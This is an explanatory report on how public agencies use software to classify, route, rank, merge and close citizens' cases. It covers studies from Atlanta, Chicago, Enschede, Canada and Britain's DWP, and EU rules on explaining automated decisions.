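# Automated Case Handling in Public Administration: Status Updates, Timelines and Priority Rules

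## What people want to know about their case

Public bodies receive many requests, complaints, letters and applications, from pothole reports to benefits letters and visa applications. They increasingly use software to work out what each one is about, which office should handle it, how urgent it is and when to mark it finished. People who send something in usually come back to ask who has it, what has been done about it, when it will be dealt with, and why somebody else's case was handled first.

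A resident of Atlanta who reports a broken pavement through the city's chatbot can later use the case number to check its status, but the chatbot shows only whether the case is open or closed. "Open" could mean that nobody has read the report or that a crew will start the repair tomorrow. "Closed" should mean that the pavement has been repaired, but it can also mean that a deadline has passed, according to a city official interviewed for *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

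### The record behind a request

A case is a request, complaint, letter or application, together with the agency's record of it. Many North American cities receive cases through a 311 system, a non-emergency contact service that residents reach by dialling 311 or through a website or app. Nearly 400 US cities and towns run one.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) shows the parts of a case clearly. The city receives 2.2 to 2.3 million requests a year. Its software assigns each request to one of more than 60 fixed categories (such as graffiti removal, rat abatement or street light repair), gives it a tracking number and, depending on the category, sends it to a department without anyone looking at it first. The department decides what the case needs and opens a work order for each step. A sewer cave-in starts with an inspection, and until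 that is done, nobody may know what other work orders will follow or which other departments will have to do them. The case stays open until the departments have completed every work order. Closure means marking the case as finished in the record, which a department can do without having solved the problem. An agency's backlog is the cases it has received but not yet dealt with.

Taking in a report and acting on it are separate jobs, usually done by separate organisations. New York's 311 system receives more than 3 million requests a year, and six city agencies deal with over 90 percent of them, according to *Principles for Open Data Curation* (2025).

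*Between Hype and Reality* (Chu and Rouault, 2026) describes how a person with a pothole to report in 1970 went to a municipal office, spoke to a frontline worker, filled in some paperwork and got a phone call soon after. This was the process "when it worked", which is an important proviso. But the same clerk did several jobs that are now more divided. The clerk worked out what the person meant, asked for the missing address, knew or could find out which crew covered the street, and was still there the following week when the person came back to complain.

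Software splits up the clerk's work. It accepts reports at any hour and spares people a long wait on the phone. But it can't process a problem that doesn't fit a category, and anything the clerk would have remembered must now be entered in a field of the record. Residents see only the fields that someone chose to display.

### What Atlanta residents expected from a status check

Atlanta added a chatbot to its 311 system in 2023. Govlaunch's *Atlanta, GA improves customer service in non-emergency situations with ATL311 chatbot* lists being able to get updates on existing cases without calling among the benefits. Zhou and her colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted to know what residents thought of using the chatbot.

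Researchers studying a city chatbot used an open records request to obtain 144 comments that users had left between January 2023 and April 2024 in a survey shown after each chat. They also interviewed 16 people (11 residents, four community leaders and one government official) for 50 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees thought aloud as they tried the chatbot's three functions (searching for city information, opening a case and checking a case's status), then described the chatbot they would like to have. Two researchers coded each interview independently before the team settled on themes.

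The chatbot remained a minor channel. Between 2023 and 2024, its monthly cases rose from 836 to 1,069, and its share of all 311 requests rose from 1.79 percent to 2.58 percent.

Some users had trouble opening a case in the first place. The chatbot recognised only predefined keywords, so users had to guess the right word and then confirm the category from a long list, often over several rounds. One wrote, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Another had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. The location step was worse. The chatbot displayed the question "In which city?", and every interviewee typed "Atlanta", thinking of the metropolitan area. The question referred to the municipality, and the metropolitan area has 140 of them. Ten interviewees and eight survey respondents failed to file a report because of this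 step.

Those who did get a case number found it of little use. One community leader was given a due date two weeks out, then heard nothing, and compared the experience to a black hole. Another interviewee gave the chatbot a valid case number, but it could not find the case. A 311 representative on the phone found it with the same number and explained its status. A third interviewee understood how the city handles cases only from attending meetings of a Neighborhood Planning Unit, one of the bodies through which Atlanta residents discuss municipal business.

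In the interviews, Zhou and colleagues found that people expected a status check to include the department assigned to the case, the current status of the work order, and the anticipated timeline. A competent clerk could supply all of this without explaining how any software reached a conclusion.

Residents also wanted to know why some cases go first, but the city could tell them less about this. Officials set priorities by hand. One interviewee described a community meeting at which residents raised a damaged stretch of sidewalk, and the district's council member called it a priority and promised to fix it when money became available. Cases submitted through the chatbot had no explicit priority rule, meaning no stated criteria for which waiting case a department handles next. Another interviewee speculated that perhaps five people had to complain about a pothole before it counted.

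Chicago's Office of Inspector General found a common belief that filing the same complaint repeatedly moves it up the queue. It does not, and the duplicates make the departments' workload harder to manage.

The most serious finding in the Atlanta study rests on an interview with its only official, who said that the city's case-management software automatically closes chatbot cases at a preset deadline, even if nobody has addressed the problem. A resident could then see a case marked "closed" while the pavement is still broken. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many cases ended this way, but concerns about unexplained closures appeared in several survey comments and other interviews. One respondent suggested that the chatbot should tell residents when a case is overdue and have a person contact them.

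Staff can also close cases too early without any automation, and a performance target can encourage this just as a software deadline can. In Edmonton, auditors found "multiple definitions" of a closed ticket and units that closed tickets before finishing the work, as Taproot Edmonton reported in *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023). The auditors thought a performance indicator might be the reason, since the units believed that the city judged them on the percentage of requests closed on time.

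Sixteen interviews and 144 comments from one city cannot show how common any of these complaints is. The commenters chose to write, and at the chatbot's monthly volumes they left roughly one comment for every hundred cases. The researchers recruited interviewees through online neighbourhood groups and planning unit meetings, and they acknowledge that most already cared about civic matters, including the two who said they had never used 311. Less engaged residents might want something else from the service, or might only want the problem fixed. The chatbot worked by keyword matching, so the complaints about misunderstanding may not apply to systems built on newer language models. The complaints about status checks probably carry over better. A status check can display only what is in the record and in the databases the program can reach, so a chatbot that understood English perfectly would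 have given the same two-word status.

Evidence from other cities supports that reading. The Chicago auditors gathered more than 100 pieces of public feedback and spoke to staff in five council members' offices. Both groups also used the phrase "black hole." Yet Chicago's website displays far more than Atlanta's chatbot did, including individual work orders and an outcome for each. Residents complained that nobody had told them what the labels meant, or why a case came back as "no cause" when the problem was clearly still there. The San Diego City Auditor found that the city's reporting app showed no target dates or progress updates, and gave inaccurate or misleading closure details in 19 percent of the cases reviewed.

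### How far people go to learn what is happening

In Canada, people want to know the status of their cases enough to use freedom-of-information law to find out. The Access to Information Act gives people a right to records that federal institutions hold. Using it takes time, and Parliament did not design it as a tracking service. *Access at issue* (2021), a report by Information Commissioner of Canada Caroline Maynard, states that the immigration department received 116,928 access requests in 2019–20, almost three times as many as all other federal institutions combined. Of the department's requests, 98.9 percent concerned immigration application files.

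Maynard wanted to know why people filed access requests when the department already had an online portal showing application statuses. The portal gave little detail, and the department's template refusal letters gave hardly any reasons. Access requests did produce this information. Applicants outside Canada had no right to file one, so they went through a lawyer or another representative in the country.

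Three years later the numbers had grown. The department received 184,587 access requests in 2022–23, 78 percent of all those made to the federal government, and 182,907 the year after, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's second *Access at issue* report (2024). Requests to the border agency, which can see the same database, also more than doubled between 2019–20 and 2022–23, and the share about immigration applications rose from 41 to 77 percent. The law allows 30 days for a reply, with extensions. The immigration department took an average of 90 days on the requests it closed in 2023–24. It began the next year with 51,192 unanswered, a backlog created by people waiting on their immigration applications.

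Not all of these requests were status checks like those in Atlanta. Lawyers and consultants were the largest source, accounting for 44 percent in 2023–24, and many of them probably wanted the full file for a fresh application or a court challenge. Maynard also noted that the department had by then extended its status trackers to most kinds of application, but that the trackers still left out the reasons for a refusal or delay, which people were seeking more often than not. The figures are therefore strong evidence that people will go to great trouble to learn about their own case, but weaker evidence of how many would be satisfied with better progress updates.

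In one trial, the department began sending some refused visa applicants the officer's notes explaining the decision. It reported that access requests from the first group of visitor-visa applicants in the trial fell by 57 percent. That is a large drop from disclosing a document that already existed, but the figure is the department's own. It also concerns people whose cases had ended, and applicants who are still waiting have no decision for such notes to explain.

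Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has sent the notes with most temporary residence refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since May 2026, according to its page *Explaining application refusals* (2025, updated August 2026). Access requests had already begun to fall before this change. The department's *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Access to Information Act* records a decrease of 7.6 percent. The decrease no longer looks like progress once one adds the requests that people make for their own personal information under the Privacy Act, which Canada opened to foreign nationals abroad in July 2022.

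| Year | Access requests | Personal information requests | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 184,587 | 24,164 | 208,751 |
| 2023–24 | 182,907 | 69,720 | 252,627 |
| 2024–25 | 168,987 | 101,541 | 270,528 |

People had switched to a different request form, and the total number of requests rose each year. The immigration department still received 83.3 percent of all federal access requests in 2024–25, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The vast majority of those requests were about clients' applications.

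At least 13 percent of calls to Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), are from people chasing progress, according to an estimate cited in *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC service says NAO* by ICAEW, the accountants' institute. These calls belong to a broader category, "failure demand", which also includes calls caused by HMRC's own failures and delays or by customers' mistakes. HMRC estimated that failure demand made up 72 percent of its calls in 2023–24, up from 65 percent in 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*.

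Even the smaller figure matters, because answering calls about progress takes staff away from the post, which lengthens delays and prompts more calls. The authority cut back its helplines in 2023 partly so that staff could clear the backlog, which it expected would reduce the number of such calls. The National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024) instead recommended faster work on letting customers follow their cases online, noting that the authority's reliance on paper post made progress harder to track.

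### Withheld, unrecorded or hard to interpret

A person may be unable to find out what is happening to their case for three reasons. The agency may be withholding the information. It may never have recorded the information, or never linked it to the case. Or the software may have sorted the case by a calculation that even its operators cannot easily explain. People tend to call all three a lack of transparency, but a remedy for one does not fix the others.

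Withheld information is the simplest to fix. Chicago's auditors describe a pothole case that the public website marked as completed, with an instruction to see the remarks. The remarks explained that the crew had left the pothole alone because of road construction. Departmental staff, 311 staff and council members' offices could all read them, but the resident could not. The Canadian officers' notes were also withheld until the department began sending them out. To fix this, an agency has to decide to disclose the information and do some editing. 311 staff in Chicago and elsewhere warned that raw notes could confuse people more than they help, and the Canadian department removes private or security-sensitive passages. An agency may also have good reasons to withhold something, in which case it can state and defend that decision.

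Requiring agencies to disclose their records cannot produce information that was never recorded. Chicago's software has no "duplicate" outcome for work orders, so staff who find that a report repeats an earlier one must choose another. Building inspectors and animal control staff choose "no cause", which tells the resident that there was never a problem. This is worse than a blank because it is false, and publishing more of the record would spread the error. Photographs that crews store in other departments' systems do not carry over to the 311 record. Denver's auditor wrote in El Comercio de Colorado (2026) that once 311 transfers a case to another agency, it neither closes the case nor sends the resident a message about the outcome, and it cannot confirm that the agency is responding promptly. Atlanta's chatbot could not retrieve a case that phone staff could see. Fixing these problems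 requires new fields, links between databases and changes in staff habits, which take longer and cost more than a decision to publish.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) filed 42 open records requests in 23 US states, seeking essential information about six predictive programs that governments used. Almost none of the requests produced what they considered meaningful transparency. Brauneis and Goodman attribute this partly to overbroad trade secrecy claims, but they dispute the conventional view that secrecy is the main obstacle.

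With keyword matching, as in Atlanta, an employee can look up which word led to which category. A classifier that has learned from thousands of past cases is harder to interpret. It computes a score for each category from a great many numerical weights, and no single weight explains the result. Publishing all the weights would not help a resident understand it either. Testing helps, either by giving the model cases whose right answer is known or by changing a detail in one case to see whether the result changes. An agency can also choose a simpler method whose workings people can read.

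Most of what people in these studies wanted to know, such as which department has the case, whether a crew has visited or why an officer refused a visa, is in a record or should be. Officials don't answer these questions by pointing to the complexity of the algorithm. Explaining the algorithm may matter more, however, as cities improve the systems that take residents' requests. Zhou and colleagues regard large language models, the technology behind current general-purpose chatbots, as the most promising way to understand what residents write, but warn that they also produce inaccurate answers. A city that adopted one would spare people the 50 questions, but the model's choice of category would be much harder to explain than that of a keyword list. The status check would not improve unless the city also connected the model to the departments' work orders.

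## How software classifies, routes, ranks and closes a case

Before sending a crew, an agency has to decide what a report is about, which department is responsible, how urgent it is and whether someone has already reported the problem. Officials call this triage, and agencies usually combine several programs to do it, some of which only apply a fixed list of rules. Each step depends on the one before, so a report in the wrong category goes to the wrong department, gets the wrong urgency and may be closed without a repair because that department found nothing it was responsible for fixing.

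The table gives the least that an agency needs to record at each step if it is to explain the case later.

| Step | What the software settles | What the agency must record |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Which form, question or service the person sees | The person's own words, photo or scanned page; the options on offer and the one chosen; the time and channel; searches that led nowhere |
| Classification | The category | The category and its score; the runner-up and its score; the version of the model and the threshold in force; the category before and after any correction, and who changed it |
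| Routing | The department | Every department that has held the case, with dates, and the rule or person that sent it there |
| Ranking | The place in the queue | The urgency class or flag, what triggered it, and whether a person reviewed it |
| Merging | Whether two reports concern the same problem | A link to the surviving case, the grounds for the match, and everyone who reported the problem |
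| Closure | Whether the case is finished | The reason (work done, nothing found, merged, passed on, refused, deadline expired), who or what closed it, and any evidence |

### Intake

Suppose a resident of Enschede, a city in the east of the Netherlands, types "The rubbish bin is broken" into the municipality's online form. Enschede uses software called Signalen, and its entry *Reports Public Space* in the Algorithm Register describes how the software works. The register is a public list in which government bodies describe the software they use to handle cases or make decisions. According to the register, Amsterdam developed Signalen and released it as open-source software, and several other Dutch municipalities now run it.

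People in Enschede used to pick a category themselves from a long list, and wrong choices sometimes delayed their reports. Amsterdam had the same trouble, and residents there filed 25 percent of reports under "other", according to Google's *People think in problems*. "People think in problems and not in governmental categories," said Erkelens. Erkelens's team responded by asking residents for a description or a photo and training a model to choose among more than 60 categories.

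Free-text search can fail too. New York's 311 app now steers users to an AI search. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes typing "sewer backup" into the app after the fire department traced a foul smell in an apartment building to that cause. The query described the problem plainly, but the search did not produce the right answer. One journalist's account doesn't show how often this happens. If a resident gives up at this point, no case is created, so an agency that counts only cases will not notice the failure.

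### How Signalen chooses a category

Signalen's classifier splits the report into words and weights each one by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that occur in this report but in few others. In its standard form, the weight is the number of times the word occurs in the report, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of all past reports to those containing the word. For example, with invented figures, if "rubbish" occurs once in the report and appears in 500 of 10,000 past reports, its weight is ln(10,000 ÷ 500) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If "the" also occurs once but appears in 9,000 past reports, its weight is about 0.1.

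Logistic regression, a statistical method, then turns the weights into a score for each category. The program first uses past reports with known categories to calculate a coefficient for every pairing of a word and a category. The coefficient is high if the word makes that category more likely. To score a new report for a category, the program multiplies each word's weight by its coefficient for that category and adds up the results. The figures below are also invented.

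| Word | Past reports containing it | Weight | Coefficient for waste | Coefficient for street furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| rubbish | 500 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| bin | 300 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| broken | 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total for waste is (3.0 × 0.4) + (3.5 × 0.1) + (2.3 × 0.2) = 2.01, and the total for street furniture is 1.92. To get percentages, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each total, which gives 7.46 for waste and 6.82 for street furniture. It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all categories. If the other categories together contribute 6.45, the sum is 20.73, so waste scores 36 percent and street furniture 33 percent. Working versions usually add refinements, such as an adjustment for the length of the report.

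Software like this needs a confidence threshold, the score below which it passes a case to a person. Enschede's threshold is 40 percent. The bin report scores below that, so it gets the label "other" and goes to the municipality's contact centre, where an employee picks a category. The only risk Enschede names is that such a report takes slightly longer to reach the right department.

That leaves out the mistakes made above the threshold, and 40 percent is a low threshold. If the bin report had scored 45 percent for waste, Signalen would have sent it straight there, even though the score implied that the report more probably belonged somewhere else. A low threshold can still make sense when there are dozens of categories, since a score of 45 percent may be far ahead of the next candidate. But departments then have to catch the errors, and Enschede relies on them to do so, sometimes with help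 from the contact centre. The entry does not give the share of reports that fall below the threshold or the share of errors above it. A score of 45 percent is also not necessarily right 45 times in 100. To find out, an agency has to compare past scores with the categories that staff finally chose, a check known as calibration. *Multilingual Sentiment and Topic Analytics for FixMyStreet Brussels* describes a pipeline that includes this check.

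The main advantage of this kind of model is that staff can explain its choice in a single case. In the invented example, "rubbish" supplied 1.2 of the 2.01 points for waste, and "broken" supplied 0.92 of the 1.92 points for street furniture, so the words pointed to two departments. Staff can still explain this a month later only if the system stored both scores and the model version, because Enschede regularly retrains the classifier on new reports and staff corrections.

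Retraining can correct the software's errors only if somebody has fixed them in the record. If the waste crew repairs a bin without changing the case's wrong category, the error becomes a training example.

Photos might help with reports like this one. Jansen, working with Amsterdam's AI team, compared the city's current classifier with models that combined text and images. The city's classifier had by far the highest macro precision, which is the share of reports in each category that belong there, averaged over all categories. The best combined model did better on overall accuracy and on macro recall, which is the share of each category's reports that the software finds, averaged in the same way. So departments in Amsterdam receive fairly few stray reports from the current system, but more of the reports meant for them end up elsewhere than with the best combined model.

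### Overlapping categories and the human check

Even a person might hesitate between waste and street furniture, and some categories overlap so much that a better model would not help. In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) found this with 10,000 real appeals to a Russian government agency. Russian federal law divides appeals into complaints, applications and proposals. A complaint asks the authorities to restore or protect a right that someone has violated. An application asks for help in exercising one's rights, but it can also report a violation or criticise a public body. A letter that reports a fault and asks for its repair can therefore be both a complaint and an application.

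Three experts checked and corrected the labels that the agency's operators had given the letters in their daily work. Beskorovainyi trained several models on 7,000 of the letters, tuned them on another 1,500 and kept the last 1,500 for a single final test. Judged by the experts' labels, individual operators had been right 67 percent of the time. A model built on TF-IDF weights scored 75 percent, a small neural network that processes the words in order scored 78 percent, and BERT, a larger language model, scored 82 percent.

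The smaller network made 330 errors on the test letters, and 158 of them (48 percent) were mix-ups between complaints and applications. Beskorovainyi read 100 of the misclassified letters and judged that 42 contained two requests of different types, such as a report of a broken lift and a request to repair it. A system that allows one label per letter cannot classify those letters correctly. The simpler remedy is to allow two labels or redraw the categories.

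The agency nevertheless put the 78 percent model into service, mainly because it was quicker to retrain and an operator confirms or corrects every result before the letter is forwarded. A more accurate model would have needed fewer corrections, but operators would still have had to check every letter. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25 minutes, of which the model takes less than two seconds and an operator's checking takes almost all the rest.

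Waiting also builds up at the human check. In a stress test with five reviewers, average handling time rose to 12.8 minutes with 20 letters in the system at once and to 18.6 minutes with 100, while the model stayed just as fast. An increase is believable, but this one is oddly small, since five people who need ten minutes for each letter would take well over three hours to clear 100 letters that arrived together. Beskorovainyi acknowledges that the protocol for the timings is not available. Still, an agency that promises a human check on every case has to staff it, and residents will wait longer if there are too few reviewers.

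The check may also be weaker than it looks, because operators confirm the model's labels, and operators working alone were right less often than the model. Beskorovainyi does not report how accurate the confirmed labels were. In an audit of live cases, operators judged more than 95 percent of the model's classifications correct, but they could see the category the system had assigned. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing that figure with the 78 percent from the test.

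Another reason for caution is that all the letters come from one private dataset. Near-identical letters could have landed in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the models' scores. The experts started from the operators' labels, which may inflate the operators' scores. The comparison with operators covers the legal type of a letter, not the department that should get it. Nobody checked whether errors are more common for some groups of people or styles of writing. Beskorovainyi also led the development of the commercial product that contains the classifier. The pattern of errors is more trustworthy than the time savings because it follows from the wording of the law, where anyone can check it.

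Beskorovainyi says the project's most useful engineering decision was to log every field before and after an operator touched it. Any agency needs such a log to distinguish a correction from a routine click on "confirm".

### Routing, and who confirms it

Once the contact centre employee in Enschede has chosen the category "street furniture", routing the report is simple because each category belongs to a department. Chicago's system also uses a table that matches categories to departments. Because the category determines the department, a misread request ends up with the wrong one, as Zhou and colleagues note of chatbots like Atlanta's.

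A routing table is not enough when a problem involves several departments and one has to take the lead. Liaoning province in China uses DeepSeek, a large language model, to choose the lead department for cases from its 12345 hotline for public complaints and questions. Zhang Shijia, the head of the hotline's technical department, said that staff used to choose correctly about 85 percent of the time and that the model, drawing on past cases, does so more than 95 percent of the time (Ma, 2025, *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*). Guangzhou has also added DeepSeek and other technology to its hotline, and the municipal government puts the accuracy of its call routing at 97 percent. Longgang district in Shenzhen had 40 AI applications in early 2025, including an "intelligent referral" tool for residents' requests (Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat, 2025, *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*).

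None of these accounts makes clear whether an employee confirms each referral. Futian, another Shenzhen district, gave each of its 70 "digital employees" a "human guardian" who answers for its mistakes but need not look at every case. The district upgraded the programme in 2026, and EyeShenzhen (2026) lists "autonomous decision-making" among the new capabilities. Shenzhen Government Online gives a more modest example, in which an agent sorts past work orders by type and traces the causes of problems, without affecting the progress of any resident's case. This work used to take staff between two weeks and a month for each sector.

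In Raleigh, North Carolina, AI agents route city employees' requests to the internal service desk and carry out common tasks without human intervention, according to Andrews in *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services*. The agents resolve nearly half of IT support requests on their own. The city has set a target of 85 percent and plans to extend the agents to services for residents.

Residents of Kyle, Texas, already use an AI agent for 311 services. Route Fifty's *Growing Texas city turns to agentic AI to help with customer service* (2025) describes "Agent Kyle" as a way to answer questions and resolve issues that people report to 311. Salesforce, which makes the underlying product, counts more than 12,000 requests since the launch and mentions time estimates and status tracking, but does not say whether staff confirm which department should handle a request. Cincinnati's chat service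 instead guides people through set paths. According to the City of Cincinnati's *ECC Launches First-In-Region Chat Technology for 311 City Services*, trained staff review the requests before delivery to make sure each one goes to the right department.

There is a fair argument for dropping the individual check. If Liaoning's figures are right, its staff sent about one difficult case in seven to the wrong lead department, and a model that gets one in twenty wrong would spare many people a delay. But these are the agencies' own figures, and the Russian audit suggests that people easily agree with a category they can already see. To be useful, an accuracy figure needs an explanation of who judged the answers, whether they saw the model's choice first, and how they picked the cases. Even with 97 percent accuracy, a hypothetical hotline that takes 10,000 calls a day would send 300 people a day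 to the wrong place.

When no person is involved, the log is the only evidence of how the software chose a department. A large language model can produce a plausible reason on request, but a reason written afterwards does not prove what led to the choice. The log therefore needs to record the text the model received, its instructions and version at the time, and the other departments it could have chosen.

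### Ranking urgent letters

Many agencies set a case's urgency by its category, such as "broken bin", so an error in classification also changes the wait. A priority rule then determines how to schedule work between urgent and less urgent classes. Software can also check the text itself for signs of urgency. The largest example with a detailed public description handles letters to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system.

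The Department for Work and Pensions uses the term Whitemail for post that it has no automatic handling rules for, roughly everything other than its own forms. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the department's public record from November 2025, describes two tools that together scan about 25,000 documents a day. One searches for signs that the writer is vulnerable, with themes such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse and financial hardship. The other assigns each letter to one of nine themes, such as a change of address or bank account, so that staff can pass it to the right benefit team.

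Software converts the scanned letter, including handwriting, into text and removes personal data. If the vulnerability scanner then finds a sign of vulnerability, it puts the letter's reference number and theme on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases to the benefit teams or to specialists, who look at the letter and decide whether to step in. Letters without a flag go to the second tool, which assigns a theme. Another field of the record, though, describes a theme label for every document, so it is unclear whether a flagged letter about a new address also gets its label.

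Both tools use a version of BART, a language model from Facebook, with about 406 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its developers trained this version on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To sort a letter, the department pairs it with a statement such as "this letter is about a change of address" and uses the model's score for "implies" as the score for that theme. This is known as zero-shot classification, because the model needs no past letters with correct labels. The method is convenient, but the result can depend on the wording of the statement. Unlike in Enschede, staff also have no list of word weights to consult.

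The evidence that the tools work is weak. Developers tested them on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and the model passed "without failure". But a model that misses 18 percent of letters on a theme would still get a perfect score on 15 letters about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that synthetic letters are as hard to interpret as real ones from people in distress.

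Staff then reviewed the model's output every day in a controlled live setting and adjusted the thresholds, which improved precision (the share of flags that are correct). The department also measured recall (the share of vulnerable people the scanner finds), but it publishes neither figure, so the share the scanner misses is not publicly known.

Suppose 250 of the 25,000 documents received in one day come from people who need urgent help, and the department tries two thresholds.

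| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Letters flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged letters from people who need urgent help | 200 | 160 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Urgent letters missed | 50 | 90 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 36% |

The higher threshold leaves 40 more people a day unnoticed, but it looks like a clear improvement to the team that works through the daily list, because far fewer of the letters are false alarms. Reviewing the list can never reveal the missed people, because they are not on it. To find them, the department could read a random sample of unflagged letters. With the lower threshold, 5,000 of those would contain about ten urgent ones. It would take less work to start with people whom staff identified as vulnerable by some other route and check whether the scanner had flagged their letters.

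When the scanner misses a vulnerable person's letter, the letter still goes through the Department for Work and Pensions' existing procedures, which the scanner supplements. But the department said in a 2024 ministerial letter that finding vulnerable people in the post now takes a day rather than weeks, so anyone the scanner misses may still face the longer wait.

In *DWP AI*, Dent used freedom-of-information requests to learn that the department had introduced Whitemail scanning in 2023 with a "pre-trained" model, and asked who had trained it and whether it identified everyone vulnerable. Later public records identify who trained it. When a member of parliament asked in February 2025 how effective the programme was, Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, replied as the responsible minister that the department had widely adopted the tool because it improved customers' experience,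 but gave no accuracy figure.

Under "Appeals and review", the record gives "N/A", on the grounds that the output does not affect whether people get a benefit or how much they get. It does affect how soon somebody reads a plea for help. Whether such sorting counts as a decision in law is a separate question. An internal data protection assessment similarly stated that people whose letters the tool scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative", according to *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks revealed* (Toth, 2025). Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process such information without claimants' knowledge and consent. The department published its record ten months later. The record is informative about the tools, but a letter writer would have to know it exists and look for it.

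Staff would also find it hard to reconstruct what happened to a particular letter. They can retrieve the original scan, but the department deletes the data it uses for classification and keeps only the result. The record lists the model's version as "N/A", and the thresholds have changed. If someone asks in a year why their letter was not flagged, staff could run the scan through the current tool, but the result might differ.

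### Merging and closing

Suppose a neighbour of the first resident in Enschede reports "Litter all over the pavement by the school", and the litter comes from the same broken bin. Enschede's register entry does not describe how the city handles duplicate reports, but software that detects them generally compares their text, place and time. The two descriptions share hardly any words, so a program that relied on text would miss the match. A program that relied on location would find it, but might also merge reports about two broken bins on opposite sides of the street.

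Wrongly matching two cases as duplicates is worse than missing a match, because it ends a case that nobody has looked at, while a missed match wastes an agency trip. Beskorovainyi's system matches related appeals that arrive through different channels, but the study does not evaluate how well. Since matching will sometimes go wrong, each person should keep their own case number, with a link to the surviving case, so that staff can undo the merger. The record also needs a separate outcome for duplicates, which Chicago's record lacks.

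Software can close a case when the last work order is complete or when a deadline passes, as happened in Atlanta. An agent adds a third possibility because it can carry out a task and then mark it as resolved. The definition of "resolved" then matters, particularly where a city has set a target for it, as Raleigh has. Salesforce reports that nearly 90 percent of Kyle's users "got their questions answered or issues resolved" during their first call. Repairs such as filling a pothole can't be completed during a phone call, so the figure must include much besides finished repairs. Recording separate closing reasons for "question answered", "request accepted" and "work done" would make such figures meaningful.

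Each report also needs its own reason for closing, even after a merger. Suppose the software merges the two Enschede reports under waste, and a crew sweeps up the litter, empties the bin and closes the case. Both residents see "closed". The neighbour has what they asked for, but the bin is still broken, and the first resident can learn that from the record only if it shows what the crew did.

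## When the law requires an agency to explain automated sorting

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offers no appeal against the software that scans benefit claimants' letters for signs of distress, because the output doesn't change anyone's benefit. Other agencies could make the same argument about software that routes pothole reports or assigns visa applications to queues. Most legal duties to explain apply to decisions, so an agency's duty to explain its sorting often depends on whether the sorting counts as a decision or only as preparation for one.

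The European Union has the most detailed rules, in two laws that can lead to different results for the same software. The duty to explain depends on whether a person took part in the decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and on the software's purpose under the AI Act.

### The duties in the GDPR

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Some of its duties apply no matter how an agency sorts its cases. Article 13 requires an agency that collects data from someone to tell that person at the time why it wants the data, what legal basis it has for using it and who will receive it. Article 14 extends this to data the agency gets from elsewhere. Under Article 15 people can ask for a copy of their own data, and the agency normally has a month to reply. The person who reported the broken bin in Enschede could ask for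 the record of that report, which probably includes the category and any stored score.

All three articles also impose a stronger duty on the agency to disclose any automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences for the person. They require this "at least" for the decisions described in Article 22, so an agency may explain more, but its legal position is much weaker if it explains less.

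Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can make such a decision only with the person's explicit consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Public bodies usually have to rely on such a law. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

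An agency can therefore argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official made the decision. Under joint guidance issued by Europe's data protection authorities in 2018, the official must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must actually consider the case. Clicking "confirm" on whatever the software suggests is not enough. The agency can also argue that the software did not make a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed that argument in a case about credit scores.

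### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

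The Court rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that people would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

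It is less clear how far this reasoning applies when one agency does both the sorting and the deciding. The agency has all the information, so the gap that troubled the judges need not arise. But it can arise if the agency explains only the official's final decision and treats the sorting as an internal matter. The broader point that a formal division of labour does not settle who decided also applies inside an agency. I expect most disputes to be about evidence of how often officials depart from the software's suggestion and what happens when they do.

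### What the explanation has to contain

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an organisation must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in February 2025, in a case about a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had turned down based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

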